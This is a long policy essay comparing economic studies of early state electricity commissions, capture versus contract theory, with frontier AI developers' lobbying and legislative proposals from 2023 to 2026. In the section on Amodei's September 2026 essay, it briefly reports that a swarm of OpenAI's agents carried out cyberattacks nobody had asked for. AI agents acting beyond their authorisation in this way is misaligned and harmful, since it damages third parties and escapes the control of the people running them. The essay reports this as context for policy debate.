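In 1917, electricity was 10 percent cheaper in state A, which had a commission, than in state B, which did not. State A's price had also fallen after its commission arrived, but better technology was lowering prices everywhere. If state A's price had fallen as fast as state B's, it would have been 3.2 cents in 1917. The actual price was 3.6 cents, 12.5 percent higher than this comparison predicts.

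This last calculation is reliable only if the two prices would have moved together without the commission. They might not have, mainly because states did not adopt commissions at random. Joskow and Rose warn that the conditions that lead a state to regulate an industry often affect the industry's prices too. If state A's price was low in 1912 because two local companies were fighting a rate war, it might have recovered by 1917 even without a commission.

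Researchers have to decide what counts as regulation. Electric companies in states without commissions still needed city franchises, so the comparison is between state and city control. Commissions also differed in strength, and a study that groups weak commissions with strong ones will tend to underestimate the effect of the strong ones.

The dates when regulation began are also uncertain. Several of the studies below treat a law as effective three years after the legislature passed it, because a new commission needs time to start work. Bradley dates Michigan's regulation of electricity to 1919, but *Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) dates it to 1909. In a comparison of 1912 with 1917, that difference would change which group Michigan belongs to.

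### Stigler and Friedland's error

In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested whether commissions had lowered electricity prices, nine years before Stigler published his theory of regulation. Economists had generally assumed so without checking, according to Sam Peltzman's essay in Chicago Booth Review (1993).

In *What Can Regulators Regulate?*, Stigler and Friedland compared electricity prices in states with and without regulation in the early 1920s, when about a third of states had none. They used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to account for income, the share of people living in cities, the price of fuel and the amount of cheap hydroelectric power. They found that prices differed by less than 5 percent between regulated and unregulated states, a gap that chance could easily explain.

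Stigler and Friedland concluded that commissions had little control over prices because customers and investors had enough alternatives. They called the large number of commission rulings "conclusive proof, not of effective regulation, but of the desire to regulate" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2023).

Friedland later discovered that they had greatly underestimated the effect, and Peltzman recalculated it from the original data. They had coded regulated states as 10 instead of 1, which made the estimated effect ten times too small. They had also used common (base-10) logarithms instead of natural ones. For illustration, a coefficient of −0.0125 would look like a price cut of about 1 percent. Multiplying it by 10 gives −0.125, and 10 to the power of −0.125 is 0.75, a cut of 25 percent.

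The corrected estimates imply that regulation lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half. The statistical evidence remained marginal, so these differences could be due to chance. The bigger problem is that Stigler and Friedland compared states after most of the commissions had been created. Like the comparison of states A and B in 1917, theirs cannot show whether commissions made electricity cheap or states with cheap electricity created commissions.

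Joskow and Rose add that even a true finding of no difference would not have proved commissions useless, because a company with no regulator might not have been able to charge much above its costs. In the 1920s most households used electricity mainly for lighting, and as late as 1925 factories generated more than half of the power they used.

### Jarrell and the states that acted first

In *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (1978), the economist Gregg Jarrell compared pre-commission prices in states that adopted regulation early with those in states that adopted it later. The paper uses census figures for 1912, when by Jarrell's count only five states had effective regulation, and 1917, when twenty-five did.

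Bradley quotes figures showing that in 1912 the early group had prices 46 percent lower, gross profits 38 percent lower and output 23 percent higher than the later group. Geddes reports in *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* that the differences remained after Jarrell allowed for costs and demand. The change to state regulation was then associated with a 25 percent increase in the average price, a 40 percent increase in profit and a fall in output.

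These increases are probably relative to other states, as in the example of states A and B. Bradley reports that the national average price fell from 2.48 cents in 1912 to 1.97 cents in 1917. Lyon and Wilson describe Jarrell's result as a slower fall in prices rather than a rise.

Jarrell found that states with lower prices adopted regulation first, and that their prices then rose relative to those elsewhere. Most writers who cite this pattern read it as capture. If legislators had wanted to protect customers from monopoly, the states with the highest prices should have acted first, and their prices should then have fallen relative to those in other states. Jarrell concludes that the companies "were not acting suicidally" when they became the main champions of state regulation around 1910.

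Jarrell argued that competition within cities had been keeping prices down, often without duplicate wires. In many cases a city granted a competing franchise and nobody built another plant. In one case, the holder of a new franchise signed up an existing company's customers on long-term contracts at lower rates, then offered to sell the company those contracts or buy its plant. Bradley notes that about 45 firms had the legal right to serve Chicago in 1907. A state commission that controlled entry could remove the threat of new competitors.

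A later study, *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity* (Upadhyaya and Mixon, 1995), supports Jarrell's account of the timing. It used data over time and allowed for prices and regulation to affect each other. It found that authorities tended to use their powers when electricity prices, and with them the companies' profits, were falling.

Jarrell's before-and-after result has two weaknesses apart from how it is interpreted. Some of the low prices in 1912 may have come from rate wars that were about to end anyway. The comparison also ends in 1917, during wartime inflation. That year commissions approved about 90 percent of the companies' requests for rate increases, while fixed-price contracts, such as those for street lighting, held down some prices. Part of the relative increase may therefore show only that commissions let companies pass on higher costs faster.

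### How the contract theory explains the same prices

On the contract view, prices were low in the early states because city politicians were taking money that investors needed. Lyon and Wilson describe cities that threatened to admit a competitor unless the existing company paid a bribe. Many states also let cities set new rates when a franchise expired, and a city could set them too low to cover the cost of the plant.

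The electric company in the earlier example has a $1 million plant that can produce 2 million kilowatt-hours a year, and it spends 5 cents per kilowatt-hour on coal and wages. If the city cuts the price to 5.5 cents, the company will keep running, like the railroad whose rate a legislature cut to $1.10. But it will earn only half a cent per kilowatt-hour over coal and wages, and it needs 2.5 cents to give investors a 5 percent return. Economists call the money a company earns above its running costs a quasi-rent.

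Suppose the town would buy 3 million kilowatt-hours a year at 5.5 cents each, and 200,000 fewer for every cent added to the price. The table compares the city's price with the prices under two kinds of state commission. One sets a price that covers the company's costs, including a fair return, and the other lets the company charge far more.

| | City holds the price down | Commission protects investment | Commission serves the company |
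|---|---|---|---|
| Price per kilowatt-hour | 5.5 cents | 7.5 cents | 11 cents |
| Kilowatt-hours customers want | 3.0 million | 2.6 million | 1.9 million |
| Kilowatt-hours sold | 2.0 million | 2.6 million | 1.9 million |
| Income after coal and wages | $10,000 | $65,000 | $114,000 |
| New plant | None, because nobody will finance it | 30 percent more capacity | None, because the old plant is big enough |

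The price and the company's income rise under both commissions, so Jarrell's figures on prices and profits fit either theory. The order in which states acted also fits both, since a company whose income has fallen to $10,000 has a strong reason to ask for a state commission, whether a competitor or a hostile city council caused the drop.

A commission that protects investment should lead the company to build more generating capacity and increase output, while one that lets the company exploit a monopoly should lead to less of both. The fall in output that Jarrell found therefore favors the capture explanation, but five years may be too short for new plants to affect the figures.

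### Borrowing costs

Samuel Insull had promised that regulation would make investors accept lower returns. Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, tested this with data on individual companies' bonds from 1910 to 1919. They found that state regulation lowered borrowing costs, but only slightly. Output was also higher in regulated states.

For the company in the example, a cut of half a percentage point in the interest rate would save $5,000 a year, or a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour. That is too small to offset the price increases that Jarrell reported. However, interest rates on bonds may understate how much safer regulation made the industry, because a company pays its bondholders before its shareholders. So shareholders bore more of the risk from city politics and had more to gain from protection.

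Hausman and Neufeld argue that utility executives accepted rate regulation in return for a secure territory because they had trouble raising money. Lower borrowing costs are weak evidence that customers gained from this exchange. A company with a protected monopoly is a safer borrower, so its loans would also be cheaper if the industry had captured its regulators.

Higher output is better evidence for the contract view, since a company exploiting a monopoly would sell less. But Jarrell found that the early states already had higher output in 1912, before most of their commissions took effect, so high output afterwards may have had little to do with regulation.

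Taggart's *Effects of Regulation on Utility Financing* found signs that regulation influenced how electric companies raised money between 1912 and 1979, particularly in the early years of the commissions. The paper's theory allows the direction of that influence to vary between states and periods, so the finding does not favor either side.

### What the early states had in common

Two economists addressed the dispute by studying what made a state more likely to create a commission. Both used hazard models, which estimate how each characteristic of a state raises or lowers the chance that, if it has no commission, it will adopt one in a given period. By Bradley's dates, thirty states had no commission with power over electricity at the start of 1913, and nine of them gained one that year, so the average chance was 30 percent.

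Knittel (2006), in *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation*, found that states adopted regulation earlier if they were richer, had shortages of generating capacity, or had a smaller share of homes with electricity. States with a strong industrial or coal-mining presence also adopted it earlier. Knittel concluded that states created commissions in response to failures of the old system and the interests of residential customers, and that the results fit both the interest-group and the contract theories.

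The shortages are the strongest support for the contract theory here, because they suggest that companies were not building enough under city control. The share of homes with electricity is harder to interpret. Families without power had a reason to want more investment, but an established company would also want to keep newcomers out of a market with many unserved homes.

Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, asked whether states adopted commissions to create monopoly profits or to protect existing investments from corrupt cities, and found that the data fit the second explanation better. In particular, as Lyon and Wilson report, states with more generating capacity per person adopted commissions earlier. Companies in those states had more money at stake if a city council turned against them.

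Knittel links early adoption to shortages of capacity and Neufeld links it to plentiful capacity, but both can be true if the states with the most plant also had the fastest-growing demand. A company in such a state would want to protect the plant it had and raise money for more.

In *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, Giberson finds Neufeld's argument attractive but asks why protection from city politicians had to come with a monopoly. A state could in principle have protected two competing companies from those politicians. Giberson also asks what stopped state governments from taking the quasi-rents themselves.

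Lyon and Wilson offer partial answers. By 1917 the cost of generating a unit of power fell as plants grew, up to an output of about 200,000 megawatt-hours a year, enough for roughly 712,000 average customers. A plant of that size had to serve many towns, and each council could try to cut its own rate and leave the others to pay for the plant. This is a good reason to move regulation to the state, but it does not explain a ban on competitors unless two companies would both have been too small to reach that output. States were also tempted to cut rates, but a commission that treated one company unfairly risked frightening investors in every company it regulated.

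The two studies of timing also cannot show what the commissions did. Executives may have asked for regulation to protect their plants and then used it to raise prices.

### Did companies build more?

Lyon and Wilson therefore tested investment directly, using census data from 1902 to 1937. For each state and five-year period, they divided the increase in private companies' generating capacity by their capacity at the start of the period. A state that went from 100 megawatts to 220 would have a growth rate of 120 percent, which was about the average in states without effective state regulation.

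In simplified form, their main calculation is:

growth in capacity = state effect + year effect + other factors + δ × commission

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as geography, and the year effect accounts for events that affected the whole country, such as the Depression. The other factors are growth in city populations and manufacturing, how heavily companies were using their plants, and how much capacity they already had per city resident. The commission variable is 1 once state regulation is in force and 0 before. The contract theory predicts a positive δ, and the capture theory predicts a negative one.

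With all these factors included, δ was −0.46, with a standard error of 0.24, meaning that state regulation was associated with growth about 46 percentage points lower over five years. When Lyon and Wilson left out the state effects, the estimate was only −0.06, indistinguishable from zero. Their statistical tests strongly favored including the state effects, but the size of the estimate depends on this choice.

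The effect was larger where cities were growing faster. In the estimate that allows for this, state regulation lowered growth by 51 percentage points at the average rate of city growth. Lyon and Wilson calculate that, without state regulation, the average regulated state would have had 75 percent more private generating capacity in 1937, fast-growing California 195 percent more, and slow-growing New Hampshire 2 percent more.

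Lyon and Wilson point out that a more generous allowed return can discourage building, even though a company under rate-of-return regulation earns more when it invests more. The higher return lets the company charge more, so customers buy less and the company needs fewer plants. This is why the company in the table builds nothing at 11 cents.

They also considered why their results differ from Knittel's and Neufeld's. Companies or legislators may have expected commissions to encourage investment and been wrong. Another possible explanation comes from a 1979 study by Jarrell, which found unusually high book values for electric companies' property under state regulation. Jarrell attributed these to companies persuading commissions to raise the valuations. If he was right, the accounts could have shown growing investment while construction was slowing.

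This is the strongest evidence for capture in these studies, because it tests the prediction on which the two theories disagree. But slower growth in capacity does not always mean that customers lost. Insull and many reformers supported regulation partly to prevent duplicate plants, and customers could be better off if a commission stopped a second company from building a power station that the town did not need. Lyon and Wilson report that growth in output also slowed, which fewer duplicate plants would not explain. Their result conflicts with Hausman and Neufeld's finding on output, and neither pair has resolved the conflict.

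Another reason to doubt the capture explanation is that, in Lyon and Wilson's simple averages, city-owned plants also grew more slowly under state regulation than under city control, although they had no shareholders who could profit from a monopoly. Some commissions blocked city plants from expanding, so capture could still explain the pattern. But more city systems were also buying electricity from private companies, which reduced their need to build. Bradley reports that fewer than 10 percent of them did so in 1909 and more than a third did in 1923.

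The comparison also became weaker over time. By 1922 only ten states had no commission with power over electricity. Estimates for later years therefore depend on a small group, including Texas, Iowa and Nebraska, whose electric companies may have differed from those elsewhere in ways the model does not capture.

### Telephones

There is little comparable evidence on telephones. Joskow and Rose found surprisingly few studies of how regulation affected the general level of prices in monopoly utilities, and those studies dealt with electricity. The telephone studies in their survey were about how companies divided charges among calls and customers.

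States began regulating telephone companies at different times, which makes a comparison possible. Bradley counts ten states that regulated them by 1909 and more than forty by 1917. A researcher could ask whether competing exchanges survived longer, or companies installed more telephones, in the 26 states that had passed connection laws by 1913 than in the other states.

Such a study would risk the same problem as the electricity studies, because states with strong independents were probably more likely to pass connection laws. Telephone prices would also be harder to compare than electricity prices, because a kilowatt-hour is the same product in every state, while a higher telephone rate may pay for a larger network. La Crosse and Janesville, the two Wisconsin towns described earlier, are useful case studies, but they cannot show what regulation did to rates or investment across whole states.

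### The electricity studies compared

| Study | Outcome | Result | Theory it favors | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stigler and Friedland | Prices in the early 1920s | Under 5 percent difference at first; about a fourth lower with regulation after correction | Little effect at first; public interest after correction | Prices may have been low before the commissions arrived |
| Jarrell | Prices, profits and output in 1912 and 1917 | Early states began with prices 46 percent lower, then prices and profits rose relative to other states | Capture | The contract theory predicts the same changes in prices and profits |
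| Hausman and Neufeld | Bond costs, 1910–1919, and output | Slightly lower borrowing costs and higher output with regulation | Contract, weakly | A protected monopoly can also borrow more cheaply |
| Knittel | When states adopted regulation | Earlier with capacity shortages, fewer homes with electricity, and strong industry or coal mining | Both contract and interest-group theories | Several interests could explain the same characteristics |
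| Neufeld | When states adopted regulation | Earlier where companies had more capacity per person | Contract | Explains why states acted, but not what the commissions did |
| Lyon and Wilson | Growth in private generating capacity, 1902–1937 | About 46 to 51 percentage points lower over five years with regulation | Capture | Slower building may partly reflect fewer duplicate plants, and the estimate depends on including state effects |

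## What frontier AI developers have asked of lawmakers, 2023 to 2026

Economists can compare electricity prices and investment across decades, but the rules for frontier AI are too new for that. California's law took effect in January 2026, and Congress has not passed one. The evidence on what frontier AI developers want therefore comes mostly from testimony, letters, policy papers, bills and spending reports, almost all of them public. Historians of the railroads could also read private letters, such as Richard Olney's, but the AI companies have not released most of their equivalent records.

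### How the rules decide whom to cover

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Most American proposals set it at 10^25 or 10^26. A developer with 10,000 chips, each completing 10^15 operations a second, would pass 10^25 operations after about 12 days and 10^26 after about 116 days.

Lawmakers like to measure a model by the number of operations used to train it because the developer knows that number before anyone has tested what the model can do. But training methods improve, so a later model may reach the same ability with fewer operations. Many proposals therefore add a criterion based on the developer's revenue or research spending.

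### OpenAI's licensing proposal and California's vetoed bill

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licenses of developers that broke safety standards. He added that the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. A license is the kind of entry control that George Stigler expected incumbents to seek. But Altman was not commenting on an actual bill, so his testimony is weak evidence of what OpenAI would accept.

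California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, was a better test. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a weapon it helped to build.

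OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing in an August 2024 letter to Wiener that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision. OpenAI's position was consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he had asked for a federal agency. But Congress was not going to create one, so blocking the state bill meant there would be no binding rule for the time being.

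Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, as did the startup investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, who said it would deter founders and developers of open models. Anthropic, a rival lab, asked for changes, chiefly that the state punish actual harm rather than enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. After legislators accepted many of these changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

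Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a rule aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that AI rules protect big companies by burdening small ones. The episode is also a reason not to treat the developers as a single lobby.

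### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws that rely on transparency. Developers must report serious incidents to the state and publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis by a lawyer who studies AI policy, describes the three laws' transparency rules as substantially identical.

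| Law | Covers | Main duties | Company positions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audits, no release of unreasonably risky models | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic gave qualified approval after amendments | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Anthropic endorsed; OpenAI wanted federal or European compliance to count instead | In force since January 2026 |
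| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar transparency duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Anthropic supported | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |

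The dates for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for the Illinois audits from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic helped pass all three laws. This is the company's own account, and Anthropic had reason to present itself as supporting regulation.

A state that only requires publication depends on what companies choose to write. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms. The state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors give. The Illinois audits have a related problem. Each company hires and pays its own auditor, so auditors who want more business have a reason to be lenient, and the law does not explicitly authorize any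 agency to write rules that would prevent this.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This fits the idea that developers got rules they could accept. Legislators may also have copied existing practice because it was the only tested model, and because a bill requiring what companies already did was easier to pass after the veto. The pattern alone does not distinguish between the two explanations.

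### The fight over preemption

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has divided the developers more than any safety duty has. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from what it considered burdensome state AI laws, in exchange for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. That spring House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Amodei opposed the ban in a *New York Times* essay in June, arguing that Congress would be removing state rules without replacing them with a national one. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

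The White House then took up the cause. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, supported it with an estimate that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but only 131 became law, and most AI laws do not concern catastrophic risk.

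Some of the trade group's efforts have failed. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a fragmented set of rules, but the governor signed it.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment, without formally introducing it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

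The draft had 45 sections, many of them on schools, jobs and research. Its core was a federal version of the state laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal testing body, would have become a regulator with a budget of $100 million a year. It would have licensed private auditors, written rules on their conflicts of interest and set minimum standards for their work. According to Bullock, some of the transparency provisions came almost word for word from California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

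In return, the draft would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. A state might, for example, require chatbots for children to refuse certain requests. That law would apply to the companies that offer the chatbots, but they might have to change how they train the model to comply. Bullock argued that a federal court could then treat the law as a rule about development and strike it down. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written. The draft's auditing section also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate.

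On June 12, eight days after the draft came out, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. This gave developers a self-interested reason to want a statute, whatever they thought about safety, because it would set out in advance when the government may act and how a company can appeal.

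Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned the draft's frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. The bill sets tiers of duties by developer size, including independent audits, risk-management plans and incident reports, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). One sponsor, Scott Franklin of Florida, said it would reach only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and leave startups alone.

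The introduced bill barred states from adding new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force, an approach known as floor preemption. For example, if a federal law allowed 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, which it might have lost under the earlier text. The change is a setback for companies that wanted a single set of national rules, although the sponsors had not released the full revised text by November 29.

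LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the new House, which will have a Democratic majority.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own frameworks eight days apart in June 2026. OpenAI's again backed a national standard in place of state rules. It also accepted outside evaluation of frontier models, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the OpenAI document, points out that the evaluator could not block a release. The commentary adds that policymakers would have to build most of what the system needs, including its threshold definitions and assessing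 institutions. A developer can support such a plan without taking on much immediate burden.

Anthropic (2026) proposed stronger government powers in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations on a budget of $200 million would be exempt. A company that trained the same model and earned $600 million from AI would be covered, although the model would fall below the compute thresholds in California's law and the FRONTIER Act, which are ten times higher. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that only a few companies would meet the test.

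Covered developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would have to publish a risk report every six months and tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to give an independent evaluator access to its best models and its unredacted reports. The evaluator would then say in a published review whether it agreed with the company.

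The framework addresses the problem that Bullock found in the Illinois law. It suggests that an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that a company cannot choose a lenient one. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund.

Amodei's essay takes a firmer position on blocking releases than the framework published with it. In the essay, he compares AI models with airplanes and says the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail safety standards. The framework lists this as one of several options and says lawmakers could begin with a lighter approach. Under the stronger option, an agency could act if a developer skipped required reports, used an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer,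 forbid it from releasing new models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

The framework would also let the agency act only on those listed grounds, not on its own judgment of the risk, and one option would make it go to court for every remedy. These limits would protect developers from political favoritism, which the June export order had made a practical concern. They would also make the government's power depend heavily on the evaluators' competence, and Anthropic concedes that a mature market of evaluators does not yet exist.

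Anthropic's position on preemption differs sharply from OpenAI's. Anthropic says Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, federal law should displace only state rules on the same specific functions, and complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits under state law. A company trying to escape state regulation would be unlikely to ask for this, though Anthropic loses little by defending the state laws it supported because it already complies with them.

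One security provision would also help the leading developers commercially. Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. The framework asks the government to create channels through which developers can report such copying to the authorities and to each other. Copying is a safety concern because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it is also one of the cheapest ways for a newcomer to catch up.

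### Amodei's call for coordination between rivals

By July, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that the three agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about the federal government's role.

In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went beyond testing and argued that developers should slow the rate at which they improve their models. The essay gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei proposed three steps:

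- Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with checks on compliance.

The second step raises a legal problem. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk prosecution under the Sherman Antitrust Act, the law that undid the western railroads' rate agreement in 1897. A statute or official approval could remove that risk.

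Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." If three companies release models in January, March and May, and each delays its next release by 75 days, the leader stays two months ahead of the second and four months ahead of the third. A company that paused alone would lose its lead. This is a good argument that safety-minded developers need a common rule, but a critic could object that the rule preserves the existing order of companies. The effect on the public depends on whether developers use the time for safety work and whether a newcomer may still overtake them.

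Altman endorsed the September essay within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed its general direction. On September 29 the major labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had described political resistance in Washington to the executives' warnings. In October, Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reported that officials were losing patience with the executives.

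In late November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that builds better AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the plan included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The plan would also let the government block both training and release. Amodei argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

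On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A lab would have to prove its safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal is much more demanding than OpenAI's June framework, in which an evaluator could not stop a release, but it is a memo rather than a bill.

The companies' conduct is some evidence that they mean it. Anthropic says it delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. Such a delay costs far more than publishing an essay. But outsiders cannot tell how long the company would have taken anyway. By early December, none of the autumn's proposals had become law.

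### Objections from both directions

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture." He argued that a large lab can spread the fixed costs of audits and evaluators over a single family of models, while a business that makes many small custom models would have to pay them repeatedly.

If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, 4 percent at one that earns $500 million, and all of it at a startup that earns $20 million. This supports Sacks's objection if the rules reach the startup, but Anthropic's June thresholds would exempt it because its revenue and research spending are far below the limits. The objection would then apply mainly to companies just above the thresholds, which are the most likely to challenge the leaders. A firm with $490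 million in revenue would also have a reason to stay below $500 million.

Exempting small companies could leave risky models unregulated. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and modify, often with few safeguards. Newsom raised a similar objection in 2024. A high threshold addresses the charge of regulatory capture but weakens protection against catastrophe, so no single threshold can fully satisfy both Sacks and the safety advocates.

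Startups and their investors objected to SB 1047 even though few startups could have trained a model that cost more than $100 million. Many startups build products on open models published by larger companies, and they mostly feared that Meta and others would stop publishing these models if developers could be liable for what other people did with them. The startups' opposition could therefore also serve the interests of a very large company.

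Some developers and investors have preferred few binding rules. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz fought SB 1047 and supported federal limits on state laws, and the 2025 ban would have stopped state enforcement without creating any federal duties. The history of SB 53 suggests that such companies may accept a mild statute once a harsher one looks possible. Companies have therefore made three kinds of request: rules that can block a release, national rules that cannot, and no rules. Advocates of each can plausibly claim that the others serve a rival's interests.

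Amodei's September essay acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. The proposals themselves are better evidence against capture than that acknowledgment, because they would not require a license to enter the industry or set a minimum price, and they would exempt small developers. The evidence for capture is that Anthropic would face lower relative costs than its next-largest rivals and would compete under rules modeled on its own practices.

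### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies that lobby Congress must report what they spend. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta, an established technology company that lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent more than $24 million in 2024.

These reports list the bills and subjects a company discussed, but not which side it took or what it asked legislators to change. Readers therefore can't distinguish money Anthropic spent supporting audits from money another company spent opposing them. The reports also omit state lobbying, such as the campaigns over SB 1047 and the RAISE Act.

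Election money went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In August 2025, backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who gave as an individual, launched Leading the Future, a political committee that favors light national regulation, with commitments of more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Both figures come from the donors' announcements. Leading the Future must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, while a nonprofit such as Public First Action generally does not have to.

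Brockman's donation makes it harder to tell what OpenAI wanted. The company expressed support for the RAISE Act in December 2025, while Brockman, its president, was helping to fund a campaign against the law's sponsor. The public record does not show whether the company and its president disagreed, or whether OpenAI could accept the final, softened law while Brockman still wanted fewer legislators who write such laws.

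### Attempts to measure influence

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) and sorted their answers by the channel of industry influence each described. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping which issues policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information that regulators need.

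The experts mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that emphasized the wrong goals. Sacks fears the opposite, burdensome rules that keep rivals out. "Regulatory capture" can therefore refer to either of two predictions about AI, which would call for opposite remedies. Evidence that companies have influence does not favor one prediction over the other.

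The interviews record what experts noticed in 2024, before any of the three state laws existed. Experts can see a public campaign more easily than a company's choice to withhold a test result, so agenda-setting, with fifteen mentions, is not necessarily more powerful than the channel with nine. Different experts might have named other channels.

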